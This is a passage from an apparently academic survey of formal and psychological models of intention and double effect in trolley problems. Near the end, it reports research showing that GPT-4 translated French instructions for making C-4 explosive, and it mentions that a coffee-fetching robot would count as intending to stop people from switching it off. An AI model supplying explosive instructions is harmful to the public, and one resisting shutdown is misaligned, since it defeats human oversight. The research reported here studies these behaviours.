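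The query, though, tests whether the agent put the man on the side track, not why the agent diverted the trolley. Suppose the agent had innocently asked the man an hour earlier to wait on the side track. Without that request, he would not have been hit. If the modeller replaces the push in the query with the request, diverting the trolley becomes impermissible, although the agent's reasons for diverting it are the same as in the ordinary loop.

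### The same cases in weak completion semantics

In *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality* (2018), Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues express the trolley cases in a logic that they and others had developed to model human reasoning. Statements in this logic can be true, false or unknown, and a statement that no rule covers is unknown, not false. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues criticise Pereira and Saptawijaya's earlier work for lacking a general method, although they call their own examples "hand-crafted".

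In the switch case, their agent checks whether he would still save the people on the main track if nobody were on the side track. He would, so he may throw the switch. In the loop case he would not, so double effect forbids throwing the switch. These queries remove the victim from the scenario, whereas those of Pereira and Saptawijaya removed the killing or the collision.

Instead of using a counterfactual for the footbridge, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues block the action with a separate fact stating that throwing the man down is an intentional direct killing. This fact has the same function as *iKill*, but they give a reason for it: the death is a direct effect of the throw. Their rule for the throw puts a dead body on the track at once, while the trolley is still at its starting point, so taken literally, the throw kills the man before the trolley reaches him. They permit the loop under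 triple effect because the death there is not a direct effect of changing the switch.

The published footbridge encoding makes the death direct by leaving out the collision. Suppose instead that the throw puts a living man on the track and the trolley then kills him, as it kills the workman in the switch model of Dietz Saldanha and colleagues. His death is then no more direct than the death in the loop case, so the reason for calling the throw an intentional direct killing no longer applies. Double effect can still forbid the throw if the modeller uses the counterfactual from the loop case, that without the man on the track the others would die. But triple effect, as Dietz Saldanha and colleagues define it, would permit the throw.

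## Computing an agent's intentions instead of listing them

A programmer may write *iKill*, a list of goals or a duty to save the five, but in each case the system has the agent's intention because someone entered it. People who hear a trolley story have to infer the intention themselves. To explain how they do this, researchers have built models that derive an intention from what the agent does, what follows and what the agent values. If such a model could establish whether the pusher intends the man's death, the modeller would not have to make that choice.

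### Act trees

Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, proposed that people represent an action as an act tree. The idea comes from Goldman's theory of acts, and the tree links each act to a further act that the agent does by doing it. John Mikhail, a legal scholar, developed the scheme in a 2007 article and then in a chapter of his book *Elements of Moral Cognition*, *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence* (2011). A story becomes a tree in roughly five steps:

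1. Pick out the acts in the story and put them in order of time.
2. Break each verb of causing into a cause and an effect, so that "kills the man" becomes "causes the man to die".
3. Mark the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing one is good.
4. Infer the agent's end, on the assumption that people aim at good effects and not at bad ones unless there is evidence to the contrary.
5. Add legal categories such as battery and homicide wherever an act fits them.

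For the two standard cases, the result looks like this:

| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk, from the first act to the end | Moves his hand → throws the switch → turns the trolley → keeps it from killing the five | Moves his arms → pushes the man → makes the trolley hit him → keeps it from killing the five |
| Side branch | Turns the trolley → makes it hit the workman → kills the workman | Makes the trolley hit the man → kills the man |

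The last act on the trunk is the agent's end, the acts leading up to it are his means, and anything on a side branch is a side effect. Once the end is known, the means follow from the order of "by doing", so nobody has to list them. Both HERA's hand-written lists and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's derived duty left out the means.

The fourth step replaces the list of intentions. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) illustrate why an observer needs it with the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has just got up from her chair. He may have wanted to hit her, or he may have been eager to answer a question, and moral judgments can change dramatically depending on which effect the observer thinks he intended. The assumption of good intentions settles such cases by default, using the value labels. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord held that intentions can't be inferred from what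 an agent values. The risk is that a bystander who secretly hates the workman gets the same tree as anyone else when there is no evidence of his hatred.

The assumption does pass McIntyre's test, though, because it relies on judgments about which effects are bad, not on a judgment about whether the action is permissible.

### Battery without an intended death

In both trees, the killing is on a side branch, so Mikhail's pusher doesn't intend the man's death, as Wedgwood said. He does intend the trolley to hit the man, and Mikhail's rule forbids this as battery.

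Mikhail at first took his definition from the legal scholar William Prosser, who summed up battery as contact with a person that the person has not permitted and the law does not otherwise excuse. Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, found that this left out two things, the harm and the need for a voluntary act. He now defines harmful battery by three elements, which he takes from the second *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American common law:

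- a voluntary bodily movement;
- an intention to cause a harmful or offensive contact with someone;
- a harmful contact that results.

Consent and legal privileges such as self-defence come in afterwards, as defences.

American law treats a result as intended if the agent either wants it or is substantially certain of it. Mikhail separates the two, because otherwise a golfer who is sure he can't clear a pond, but tries his hardest anyway, would intend to lose his ball in the water. The bystander at the switch knows that the trolley will hit the workman, so he commits knowing battery, while the pusher commits purposeful battery. Since both acts are battery, the difference lies in where the battery falls on the tree, which is the trunk for the pusher and a side branch for the bystander. Mikhail proposes that people reject purposeful battery even for a good end, but accept a harm the agent merely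 foresees if it prevents a greater one.

This gives the usual pair of verdicts and also separates some cases that the programs mishandled. The crew in the boat dilemma seize a man and throw him into the sea, so they use harmful contact as a means. HERA could not distinguish him from the workman on the side track. Ana's injection, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic forbade, is a purposeful contact that does slight harm, but she has agreed to it and her sore arm is only a side effect.

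### What counts as battery

Someone still has to specify which contacts the rule counts as batteries, and the law defines contact broadly. It includes kicking the horse that someone is riding, snatching a book from her hand, and pulling away a chair so that she falls to the ground. It also includes using machinery to move a trolley into a person or a person into a trolley, so wobbling Thomson's handrail counts just as a shove does. There has to be a limit, since every movement of an arm pushes air against somebody. Mikhail thinks the law relies here on an intuitive physics, which a programmer would have to write down.

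Harm raises a harder question, because the pusher can again say that he wanted the contact but not its harmfulness. The word "offensive" in the second element blocks this excuse. Under the *Restatement*, an agent who means only to cause an offensive contact but causes a harmful one has committed harmful battery. Being thrown in front of a trolley against one's will is offensive whether or not it hurts, so the pusher has committed harmful battery even if he wanted only the contact.

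That is a better reply to closeness than most philosophers have given, but it requires the modeller to make a moral judgment. According to the *Restatement*, a contact is offensive if it would offend a reasonable sense of personal dignity, and what is reasonable depends on the social usages of the time and place. A modeller who encodes the footbridge case has to enter the collision as an affront to the man. Few would hesitate to do so, but this judgment is much like the −1 that someone following Pruss might assign to *place = track* in the planner.

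Consent is another input. Mikhail tested a reversed footbridge case in which an agent throws a man *out of* a trolley's path, injuring him but saving his life. Most participants approved, although the question used the same words as in the ordinary case ("throw the man"). Mikhail explains this by hypothetical consent, meaning what a reasonable person would have agreed to if asked. He also applies the idea to Foot's cave, where a man who is going to drown with the others might have agreed beforehand to be blasted out. If so, the doomed man in the boat might also have agreed to be thrown overboard, and the rule that seemed to forbid the crew's act would permit it. Mikhail concedes that such defences are harder to formalise than the three elements.

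The rule misses Johnston's fortress case. On the attackers' tree, the explosions lead directly to the surrender, and the blast's contact with the civilians is on a side branch, no matter how certain that contact is.

### Intentions from an influence diagram

Mikhail infers the agent's end from a default about good effects, but a model from cognitive science can be used to infer it from the agent's choice. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) represents a case as an influence diagram, a network of causes and effects with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, state nodes for what happens, and utility nodes for how much the agent cares about it. The agent is assumed to pick the policy with the highest expected utility. If the default is to leave a switch alone, for example, throwing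 it slightly lowers his utility.

To find an agent's intention, one takes the best outcome he could foresee and looks for the smallest sets of nodes whose removal would change his choice. In the switch case, removing the nodes for the five people takes away his reason to throw the switch, so he intends to save them. He does not intend the workman to be hit or to die, because removing those nodes would not change his choice.

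In Thomson's loop, the trolley stops only if it hits the man. The model's agent would have no reason to turn the trolley without the hit, but would still have one without the death, so it intends to hit the man but not to kill him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues don't model the footbridge, but a diagram in which the push leads to the hit, and the hit leads to both the death and the rescue, would give the same answer for the same reason.

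Whether the death counts as intended depends on how the diagram is drawn. The diagram has separate nodes for the trolley hitting the man and the trolley killing him, so removing the death leaves the hit in place. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that an intention to *harm* could explain why people think worse of turning the trolley in the loop case. That explanation requires the hit to count as a harm in itself, which neither the diagram nor Mikhail's tree specifies.

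The model has an advantage over single-action systems such as HERA because it derives intentions for whole plans. Suppose that one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can send the trolley from the side track to an empty siding before it reaches the five. Throwing only the first switch would send the trolley into the five, but an agent who intends to throw both can save everyone. The model attributes both intentions to the agent, so the lives saved can be counted over the whole plan.

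### What the experiment tested

Observers rarely know what an agent values, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added a step in which the observer infers it. The observer starts with probabilities for various desires, including a small chance that the agent wants somebody dead, and revises them by Bayes' rule after seeing what the agent does. The model then predicts how permissible people will find the action from the probability that the agent intended harm and the difference between lives saved and lives lost. In the fitted version, intention had a weight of 0.8 and lives 0.2.

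The experiment testing this had 100 participants, recruited online. Each read stories about a man named Hank who throws a switch. Each track had one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on it, in 11 combinations. Participants said whether the act was permissible, whether Hank threw the switch in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he threw it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to estimate whether Hank thinks that all lives count equally or that only loved ones matter.

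The model's predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and 0.95 with three. People were most likely to say that Hank meant to kill when he saved no more lives than he took, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. In the model, this happens because an agent who values lives equally has no reason to kill two people to save one, so an observer who sees him do it starts to suspect that he wanted them dead.

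These figures are impressive for a theory of how people detect ill will, but they don't test the closeness problem. All 11 stories used an ordinary side track, where nobody's body stops the trolley, so Hank could intend a death only by wanting it. For the loop case, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues checked only whether the model matched the direction of earlier findings. They didn't ask participants whether a man who uses a fatal collision intends the collision, the death or both.

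### A definition of intention

Kleiman-Weiner later worked with Joseph Halpern to restate the idea in structural equations. Their joint paper, *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), starts with the agent's beliefs, given as a probability for each causal model he thinks possible, and his desires, given as a utility for each complete outcome. The definition of intention also requires a *reference set* of alternatives to compare with his action.

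An agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of variables *O* if some set *O′* that includes *O* meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** If the variables in *O′* were going to take the values that *a* would give them anyway, some alternative in the reference set would have at least as high an expected utility as *a*.
- **Minimality.** No smaller part of *O′* is enough to make this true.

On this definition, an agent intends the outcomes that, if they were already guaranteed, would leave him with no further reason to act. The larger set *O′* handles agents with several motives. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he would profit from either death. If only Rufus's death were guaranteed, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, so both deaths must be guaranteed before his reason disappears. The set must also be minimal, which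 excludes the deaths of bystanders. If Louis gains only from Rufus's death, also guaranteeing Sibella's makes no difference to whether he acts, so he doesn't intend it.

Under a second definition, an agent intends a particular result if he intends to affect the variable, thinks the result is possible, and regards it as the best of the possible results. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives. He thinks survival is possible and regards it as the best result, so he intends it even if the patient dies.

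Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model the loop case in two ways. When the hit, the death and the stopping of the trolley are separate variables, the agent intends the hit but not the death. When a single variable represents both the hit and the death, he intends the death. They do not analyze the footbridge case. The following calculation is new, but it uses their definition unchanged.

Let the push cause *blocks*, which causes both *dies* and *rescued*. The pusher values the rescue at 5 and the man's death at −1, so pushing is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to him. His only alternative, refraining, is worth 0. The table shows what refraining would be worth if one variable took the value that pushing would give it.

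| Model of the footbridge (new) | What would happen anyway | Worth of pushing | Worth of refraining | Does he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate variables | The five are rescued | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Separate variables | The man blocks the trolley | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Separate variables | The man dies | 4 | −1 | No |
| One variable for blocking and dying | The man blocks the trolley and dies | 4 | 4 | Yes |

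In the third row, the man will die whatever happens, perhaps of a heart attack on the bridge, and the five will still be killed unless somebody pushes him. The pusher therefore pushes. Adding another variable to the set doesn't change the result, because any set that would make the pusher refrain already includes the rescue or the blocking, and either is enough alone. He would also push if the man were certain to survive, since pushing would then be worth 5. Neither the man's death nor his survival gives the pusher a reason to act, and the definition does not count the death as intended.

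When a single variable represents both the blocking and the death, there is no way to guarantee the blocking without the death, so the pusher intends both. The two models differ only in how finely they divide events, as the two HERA models did. What happens if he pushes, what happens if he doesn't, and how much he cares about each outcome are the same in both.

### Whose variables?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. They think a single variable for hitting and killing the man is appropriate if the agent can't even imagine hitting him without killing him. This is more principled than any answer the planners allow, because it makes how finely the model separates events depend on the agent's mind. The modeller has to find out how the pusher thinks instead of picking the shortest encoding.

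Yet it implies that a pusher who takes it for granted that trolleys kill people intends the man's death, while one who has read Bennett and can picture the man getting up and walking away does not. It is hard to see why being able to picture this should improve the second pusher's moral position when he acts the same way and is just as sure that the man will die. Anscombe objected to the idea that people can choose their intentions by directing their attention, and here they could choose them by learning to draw finer distinctions.

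Using separate variables for the man's death and his blocking the trolley shows that a formal definition can meet the requirement in *Hyperintensional Intention*. In that model, the man blocks the trolley if and only if he dies, and the pusher knows this, but the pusher intends only that the man block the trolley. The definition can separate the two effects because it depends on what would happen if an intervention broke the link between them.

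The approach also handles malice without a hand-written list. Suppose the pusher dislikes the man and values his death at 1 instead of −1. Pushing is now worth 6 to him, while a guaranteed rescue without the death is worth only 5, so he would still push even if the five were sure to be saved. He would have no reason to push only if the death were guaranteed too. He therefore intends both the rescue and the death, as would a bystander at the switch with the same feelings. If pushing took some effort, he would count as intending the death only if his pleasure in it outweighed the effort, that is, only if he would push the man even with the five already safe, which seems right. The approach distinguishes Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's two self-driving cars by what each of them values, although someone still has to supply the values.

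The modeler must also choose the reference set, which contains the alternatives to the agent's action. In one published example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job. If the alternative is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the $1,000 either way.

A similar change to the footbridge case can make even the collision unintended. Suppose, in another new version, that the pusher could stop the trolley with a crate of his own, but values the crate at 2 and the man's life at 1. Using the crate is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and pushing the man is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so he pushes the man. If the reference set contains only the crate, guaranteeing that the crate stays intact would make him use it, because that option would then be worth 5. Guaranteeing that the man's body blocks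 the trolley would not change his choice. By the definition, he therefore intends to save his crate but intends neither the collision nor the rescue. Adding "do nothing" to the reference set restores both intentions. Leaving it out would be odd, but the definition allows it, and a rule against intended collisions would then permit him to sacrifice the man to save his crate.

### Reading intentions from behaviour

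Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revised this definition for machine-learning systems. They thought its second part, about particular results, goes wrong when luck is involved. Their example is a recommender system whose goal is to keep a user watching. It can show addictive videos, or the user may fall asleep with the app running, which is an even better result for its goal. Under the 2018 definition, the system intends the user to watch only in the case where he falls asleep, because that is the best result, even though the system can't cause it.

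Ward and colleagues fix this by applying the test to outcomes in particular circumstances. An outcome is intended if guaranteeing it in those circumstances, perhaps together with other outcomes, would make some alternative policy just as good, and if every guaranteed outcome is needed for this. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision actually causes, according to its own model of the world. They also show that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the decision to something the agent cares about. The man's death on the footbridge lies on such a path, because the pusher would rather avoid it, but that isn't enough to make it intended. In the footbridge model with separate variables, their full definition gives the same answers as the table.

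Their definition counts means as intended, so a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and to stop people from switching it off before it finishes. The definition deliberately leaves out what lawyers call indirect intent, which includes near-certain side effects. Someone who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money has indirect intent to kill the passengers, but does not intend their deaths under this definition. Mikhail's knowledge-based version of battery is closer to the lawyers' view.

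The main novelty is a behavioural definition, under which an agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and values if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only for a strict gain. Under those conditions, an observer could find out what a system intends without knowing its goals.

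Ward and colleagues tried this on systems that are now several generations old. In CoinRun, a simple video game, they tested an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of it, it still went to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course. In a test of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, a user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 replied that he should call the emergency number and not try to treat himself. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, which Ward and colleagues took as evidence that it had intended the user to seek help. When instructed to make a user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user had said the word, but kept trying when the user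 said "apple".

One result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee that the user had this knowledge without changing anything else, so the test, read literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised the recipe until the new sentence named it, or that the sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

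The same difficulty would arise in testing a robot on the footbridge. Suppose that pushing takes a little effort and that the robot dislikes human deaths. If the man is about to die on the bridge anyway, the robot still pushes him, so it does not intend his death. If he is about to fall in front of the trolley by himself, the robot stays where it is, so it does intend the collision. But the man also dies if he falls, so a tester who ran only the second trial and recorded the guaranteed outcome as "dead on the track" would wrongly report that the robot had intended a death.

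## What agreement with trolley verdicts shows

The usual evidence that a formal system captures double effect is that it permits the bystander to throw the switch and forbids the push. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, for example, took their two simulated cases from 19 trolley problems that the psychologist Marc Hauser and his colleagues put to participants in 2007. They cite the participants' answers as evidence that ordinary people judge by the doctrine.

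Two trolley cases are a weak test. A program that tossed a coin for each verdict would match both one time in four, and one that forbade any action involving touching a person would match both every time without distinguishing means from side effects.

The systems also forbid the push for different reasons. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) adds another reason to those already described, since the modeller specifies by hand which facts are means to which. In the table, "splitting" means recording the collision and the man's death as separate facts or events.

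| System | Cases tested | What forbids the push | Verdict on the push after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner of Lindner and colleagues | 2 | Fused fact; act label | Impermissible with a label of −1, permissible with 0 |
| HERA, by Lindner and colleagues | 3, without the footbridge | Fused fact, in a new encoding | Permissible |
| Logic of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | 2 | Entity removal | Impermissible, unless the man's body has its own name |
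| First programs of Pereira and Saptawijaya | 6 | Intention label | Impermissible, even if the man survives |
| Event model of Berreby and colleagues (2015) | 2 | Fused event | Permissible |
| Model of Bonnemains and colleagues | 2, one of them the footbridge | Act label; hand-written means relation | Impermissible with a "bad" label, permissible with a neutral one if the modeller also rewrites the relation |
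| Influence diagrams of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | 11, without the footbridge | Nothing, unless the hit itself counts as a harm | The diagram already separates the two; the agent intends only the hit |
| Mikhail's act trees | Applied by hand | Battery rule | Impermissible |

Systems that agree about the standard pair therefore come apart as soon as a modeller divides one fact in two.

The doctrine's second condition, right intention, has little effect in several of these systems. The planner, HERA, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic leave the agent's means out of the intentions they check, so deleting the intention clause from any of them would not change the verdict on either trolley case. Bonnemains and colleagues, whose formalism cannot express intention, assume that an agent "never wishes negative facts to happen".

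So agreement on these cases is no evidence that the clause works. A test would need agents that do the same thing with different intentions, such as the two self-driving cars that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord described but did not simulate.

### A means relation written by hand

Bonnemains and colleagues describe the footbridge case with two facts, whether the man is alive and whether the five are. The agent can push the man or do nothing. Pushing him leads to the event "trolley hits fatman", after which the man is dead and the five are alive. They then apply three rules, which correspond to Mangan's conditions on the nature of the act, the means and proportionality.

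The push breaks the first rule because the modeller has labelled it bad, and the second because the modeller has stated that the man's death is a means to saving the five. Doing nothing breaks the third rule because five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved. Both options are therefore impermissible in the model. This agrees with the standard verdict on the push, but on the usual reading of the doctrine the bystander may do nothing.

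Under the means relation, one fact is a way to another if the first brings about the second "in all possible futures". The man's death doesn't meet this definition, because if he had a heart attack and died on the bridge, the trolley would still kill the five. A body on the track that stops the trolley would save them in every future, but the encoding has no fact for this and includes it only inside the event.

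Suppose we add the fact *blocked*, label it neutral, and make it, instead of the man's death, the means by which the five survive. This version is not in the paper. The push then satisfies the second rule and breaks only the first. If the modeller also labels pushing neutral, as one might label wobbling the handrail in Thomson's version of the case, the model permits the push.

The same change has a more welcome result in the case that Bonnemains and colleagues designed themselves. A military drone is on its way to destroy an enemy missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory when a missile is fired at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory in danger. It can also carry on to the launcher, which saves the factory while the missile harms the civilians. The modeller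 labels both decisions good.

The double-effect model forbids the drone to block the missile, because the modeller has written that its destruction is the way to keep the civilians safe. Whether it may carry on depends on how one compares sets of facts:

- Under one criterion, each negative fact must be proportionate to at least one positive fact. The harm to the civilians passes, since the modeller has assumed that it is proportionate to the safety of the factory.
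- Under the other, each positive fact must have a negative fact that is proportionate to it. This fails, because harming civilians is not proportionate to keeping a drone undamaged.

Under the first criterion, the drone may let people come to harm but may not sacrifice itself to save them. Bonnemains and colleagues note that the doctrine forbids self-sacrifice, and they take such results as a reason to consult several ethical theories at once. But this result comes at least partly from the encoding. The drone would have saved the civilians just as well if it had stopped the missile and survived. If the modeller adds a neutral fact for the blocked missile and makes that fact the means of saving the civilians, the drone's destruction becomes a side effect. Blocking the missile then satisfies all three rules under either criterion.

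Almost everyone would accept this redescription for the drone, but many would reject it for the man on the bridge. The two models have the same form, so the difference in judgment has to come from something they don't represent, such as the man being a person who has not agreed to be used.

Bonnemains and colleagues are unusually frank about such choices. They point out that no list of facts can be complete, that someone must select the ones that matter "or that [are] considered to matter", and that the labels and comparisons depend on the designer's society and convictions. They claim that a formal model helps people find exactly where subjectivity enters, though it doesn't remove it. In the footbridge case, for example, one can point to the single line that makes the death a means. But nothing in the model marks that line as more doubtful than the others, so a reader has to know about the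 closeness problem to look there.

### How people judge the cases

If a system is meant to reproduce ordinary moral judgment, evidence about that judgment matters as much as evidence about the system. Hauser and colleagues gave different cases to different participants and asked whether the act was permissible. About 85% permitted throwing the switch, and 12% permitted pushing the man. Few findings in moral psychology are so lopsided, which is probably why programmers have used the two cases as a benchmark.

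The two cases differ in more than whether the man is used as a means, though. The pusher also lays hands on him, and moves the victim, whereas the bystander moves the trolley. People tend to accept interventions on a threat more readily than on a person. A fairer comparison is between Thomson's loop, in which only the man's body stops the trolley, and a version with a boulder behind him that would stop it anyway. In Hauser's data, 56% permitted turning the trolley in the loop case and 72% in the boulder case, a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with 73 between the pusher and bystander cases. Mikhail found a similar gap between the loop and boulder cases, 48% against 62%, but two later studies of them found none.

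In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Hauser tested the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, using cases that did not involve physical contact. Each participant rated both kinds of harm on a scale. People judged harm as a means to be worse, but only by 0.29 of a standard deviation.

These figures come from *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017), a meta-analysis of 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. Feltz and May analysed three types of study separately because the effect sizes are not directly comparable. They also compared studies in which only the means case involved personal contact, such as pushing, with studies in which neither case did.

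| Type of study | Overall effect | With contact in the means case | Without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person rated both kinds of case on a scale | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Different people rated each kind on a scale | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Yes-or-no answers | Odds ratio 4.9 | Odds ratio about 7 | Odds ratio 2.2 |

The first two rows are in standard deviations. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The ratio of "about 7" corrects an apparent misprint. Feltz and May give its logarithm as 2.97, which lies outside their own 95% confidence interval of 1.50 to 2.45. A value of 1.97 would be in the middle of the interval and fit the other statistics they report.

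The distinction between means and side effects still affects people's verdicts when there is no contact, but much less. In one pair of experiments by Joshua Greene and colleagues in 2009, participants judged harm as a means to be 0.58 standard deviations worse than harm as a side effect when contact was involved, and no worse when it wasn't.

Feltz and May consider several explanations. Contact may help people notice that the agent is using someone, just as having your eyes open helps you see that an object is red without being a reason to think it is. Or people may react to the combination of contact and use, perhaps because together they resemble ordinary violence. People may also differ from one another. If half of them drew a sharp distinction, with a difference of one standard deviation, and the other half drew none, the average would be about 0.5, which is roughly what experimenters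 find.

The violence explanation has some trouble with cases about property. People think it is worse to use someone's rare book to divert spilled bleach from five other rare books than to divert the bleach in a way that ruins the one book as a side effect. On the other hand, Feltz found no such distinction in experiments on euthanasia, where participants cared about whether the patient had asked to die. Since end-of-life medicine is one of the main uses of the doctrine, this finding should worry anyone who wants to justify a medical program by its fit with popular opinion.

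None of the formal systems has a separate condition for physical contact. A planner that labels the push −1 and the lever 0 may capture some of people's dislike of shoving, but it does so through the act label, not the means test. If a designer removes the label and lets the means test produce the whole difference between the two cases, that difference depends only on the structure of the plan, whereas in people much of it seems to come from the shove.

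### Whether people think the pusher intends the death

We cannot tell from permissibility ratings which description of the push people have in mind. Someone who thinks the pusher intends the man's death will condemn him, and so will someone who thinks he intends only the collision but regards that as battery. The 12% figure is therefore consistent with both a fused fact and an act tree.

Asking people about wording can show more directly than their verdicts how they represent actions. Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, used a series of linguistic probes to test whether people represent actions as particular act trees predict. The first of their six studies supported a hypothesis about two classic dilemmas. Three more investigated results that the hypothesis had not predicted. If people represent the push as Mikhail's tree does, with the killing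 on a side branch, they take the pusher to intend the collision but not the death. A program with a single fact for "dead on the track" would then reach the popular verdict through a description that most people don't use.

That conclusion is tentative, because answers to questions with "by" and "in order to" have not always related to moral judgments as theories of moral grammar predict. Cushman and Young (2011) offer more general support for part of the picture. They found that the distinction between means and side effects influences moral judgment mainly through attributions of intention, and that it affects how people see actions even when morality is not at issue. On this account, people first work out what the agent intended and then judge him.

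Joshua Knobe's research suggests that moral judgments can also influence judgments about whether someone acted intentionally. In his best-known case, a company chairman hears that a programme will affect the environment, says he doesn't care about the environment, and starts the programme purely for profit. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally when the programme harms it, but deny that he helped it intentionally when the programme helps it. The chairman's attitude is the same in both versions, which differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad.

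Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy, in *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?*, found that the effect extends to some norms that merely describe what is usual, which counts against explaining it by moral disapproval alone. A shift in the attitude people take as the default towards an outcome best explained their data. When they changed the default experimentally, judgments of intentionality changed as predicted.

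Because of the effect, a survey about the footbridge case could mislead. If most participants say that the pusher killed the man intentionally, they may have inferred this from his plan, or they may be expressing how much they dislike it. The bystander at the switch also causes a death, but he is an imperfect control because people tend to regard harm as less intentional when it is a side effect and also disapprove of him less. A better check would keep the plan fixed and vary how much participants approve of it, for instance by raising the number of people saved from five to a million. If more participants then judged the push permissible but just as many said that the pusher intended the death, disapproval would probably not be the reason they said so.

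Researchers must also ask people whether an agent *intended* a harm, because the doctrine depends on that. People may agree that the chairman harmed the environment *intentionally* without thinking that he *intended* to harm it.

Such research could establish whether a program is a good model of how people think, but not whether a death is too close to a collision for the doctrine to separate them. If every participant said that the pusher intends the death, Grisez, Boyle and Finnis could answer that people were using "intends" loosely. If nobody did, Fitzpatrick could answer that they had overlooked what a crushing consists in. Feltz and May observe that philosophers have often defended double effect on the ground that it explains firm common intuitions, and the data do challenge that kind of argument. A defender who relies on intuitions about the push should want to know how far they depend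 on the physical shove.

### Rules for choosing variables

One way to stop verdicts from depending on the encoding is to restrict which encodings a modeller may use. Bonnemains and colleagues, for example, include only facts whose values change because of the agent's decision, and they require the two values of each fact to be negations of each other.

The planner's variable *man*, with the values *onBridge* and *deadOnTrack*, would violate the second restriction, because a man who is not on the bridge need not be dead on the track. However, the modeller could satisfy it by using the values *deadOnTrack* and *not deadOnTrack*, which would still treat the man's death and his position as a single fact. The push changes the man's position, his being alive and the combination of the two, so all three satisfy the first restriction.

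In 2010, Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock advised against using logically related variables in a causal model, because a modeller could mistake the logical connection for a causal one. Their rule would exclude a model with both *dead* and *deadOnTrack*, since nobody can be dead on the track without being dead. But it doesn't favour either fused or separate variables. A model with only *deadOnTrack* obeys the rule, and so does one with separate variables for place and life, because logic permits all four combinations of bridge or track and alive or dead.

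Perhaps the model should respect more than logic. A causal model can include constraints that bar certain combinations of values, and this seems made for the objection that nobody stops a trolley with his body and lives. Take the HERA-style footbridge with separate variables:

*blocks := push*

*manDies := blocks*

*fiveDie := ¬blocks*

If we add the constraint that *blocks* cannot be true while *manDies* is false, an intervention that removes the death must also remove the blocking, and the five die. The death then counts as a means even though the modeller has recorded it separately, so the push is impermissible.

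It is an attractive result until one does the same for the switch. Let *onSide* be true if the trolley is on the side track:

*onSide := switch*

*workmanDies := onSide*

*fiveDie := ¬onSide*

Neither the workman nor the man on the bridge can survive being hit by a trolley. If the modeller rules out *onSide* being true while the workman is alive, removing his death also takes the trolley off the side track, and the five die. His death then counts as a means to saving them, and the bystander may not throw the switch.

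To keep both usual verdicts, the modeller has to impose the constraint in the footbridge case but not in the switch case. One could justify this by reserving constraints for what Fitzpatrick calls constitutive relations, which would usefully give constitution a precise role in a formal system. But on Pruss's view the collision only causes the man's death, so the constraint would not belong in the footbridge model either. Somebody has to decide whether the constraint applies before the software can enforce it.

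### Whether a verdict should survive splitting

Another remedy is to allow any reasonable encoding but require the verdict to be the same under all of them. Programmers often test software this way, by changing something that should not matter and checking that the output does not change.

An unlimited requirement that verdicts never depend on the encoding is incompatible with the usual verdicts. Merging the trolley's position with the workman's death gave the switch case the same form as the published footbridge model, so a planner has to treat those two encodings alike if the actions have the same label. Under the requirement, it must then permit both actions or forbid both. A designer who wants to permit the switch and forbid the push has to rule out some encodings as illegitimate, which means taking a position on closeness.

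Philosophers would disagree about what follows if a verdict on the footbridge case does not survive *splitting*. Requiring only that a verdict survive splitting may therefore be less safe than it seems, even though more detail is usually better than less and the merged encoding of the switch case looks contrived.

Strict theorists would see nothing wrong with a planner that forbids the push when the facts are fused and permits it under the means condition when they are separate. The fused encoding left out a distinction between what the pusher chooses and what he accepts, and splitting restored it. For them, the first verdict was the mistake. (They may still condemn the push as unfair.)

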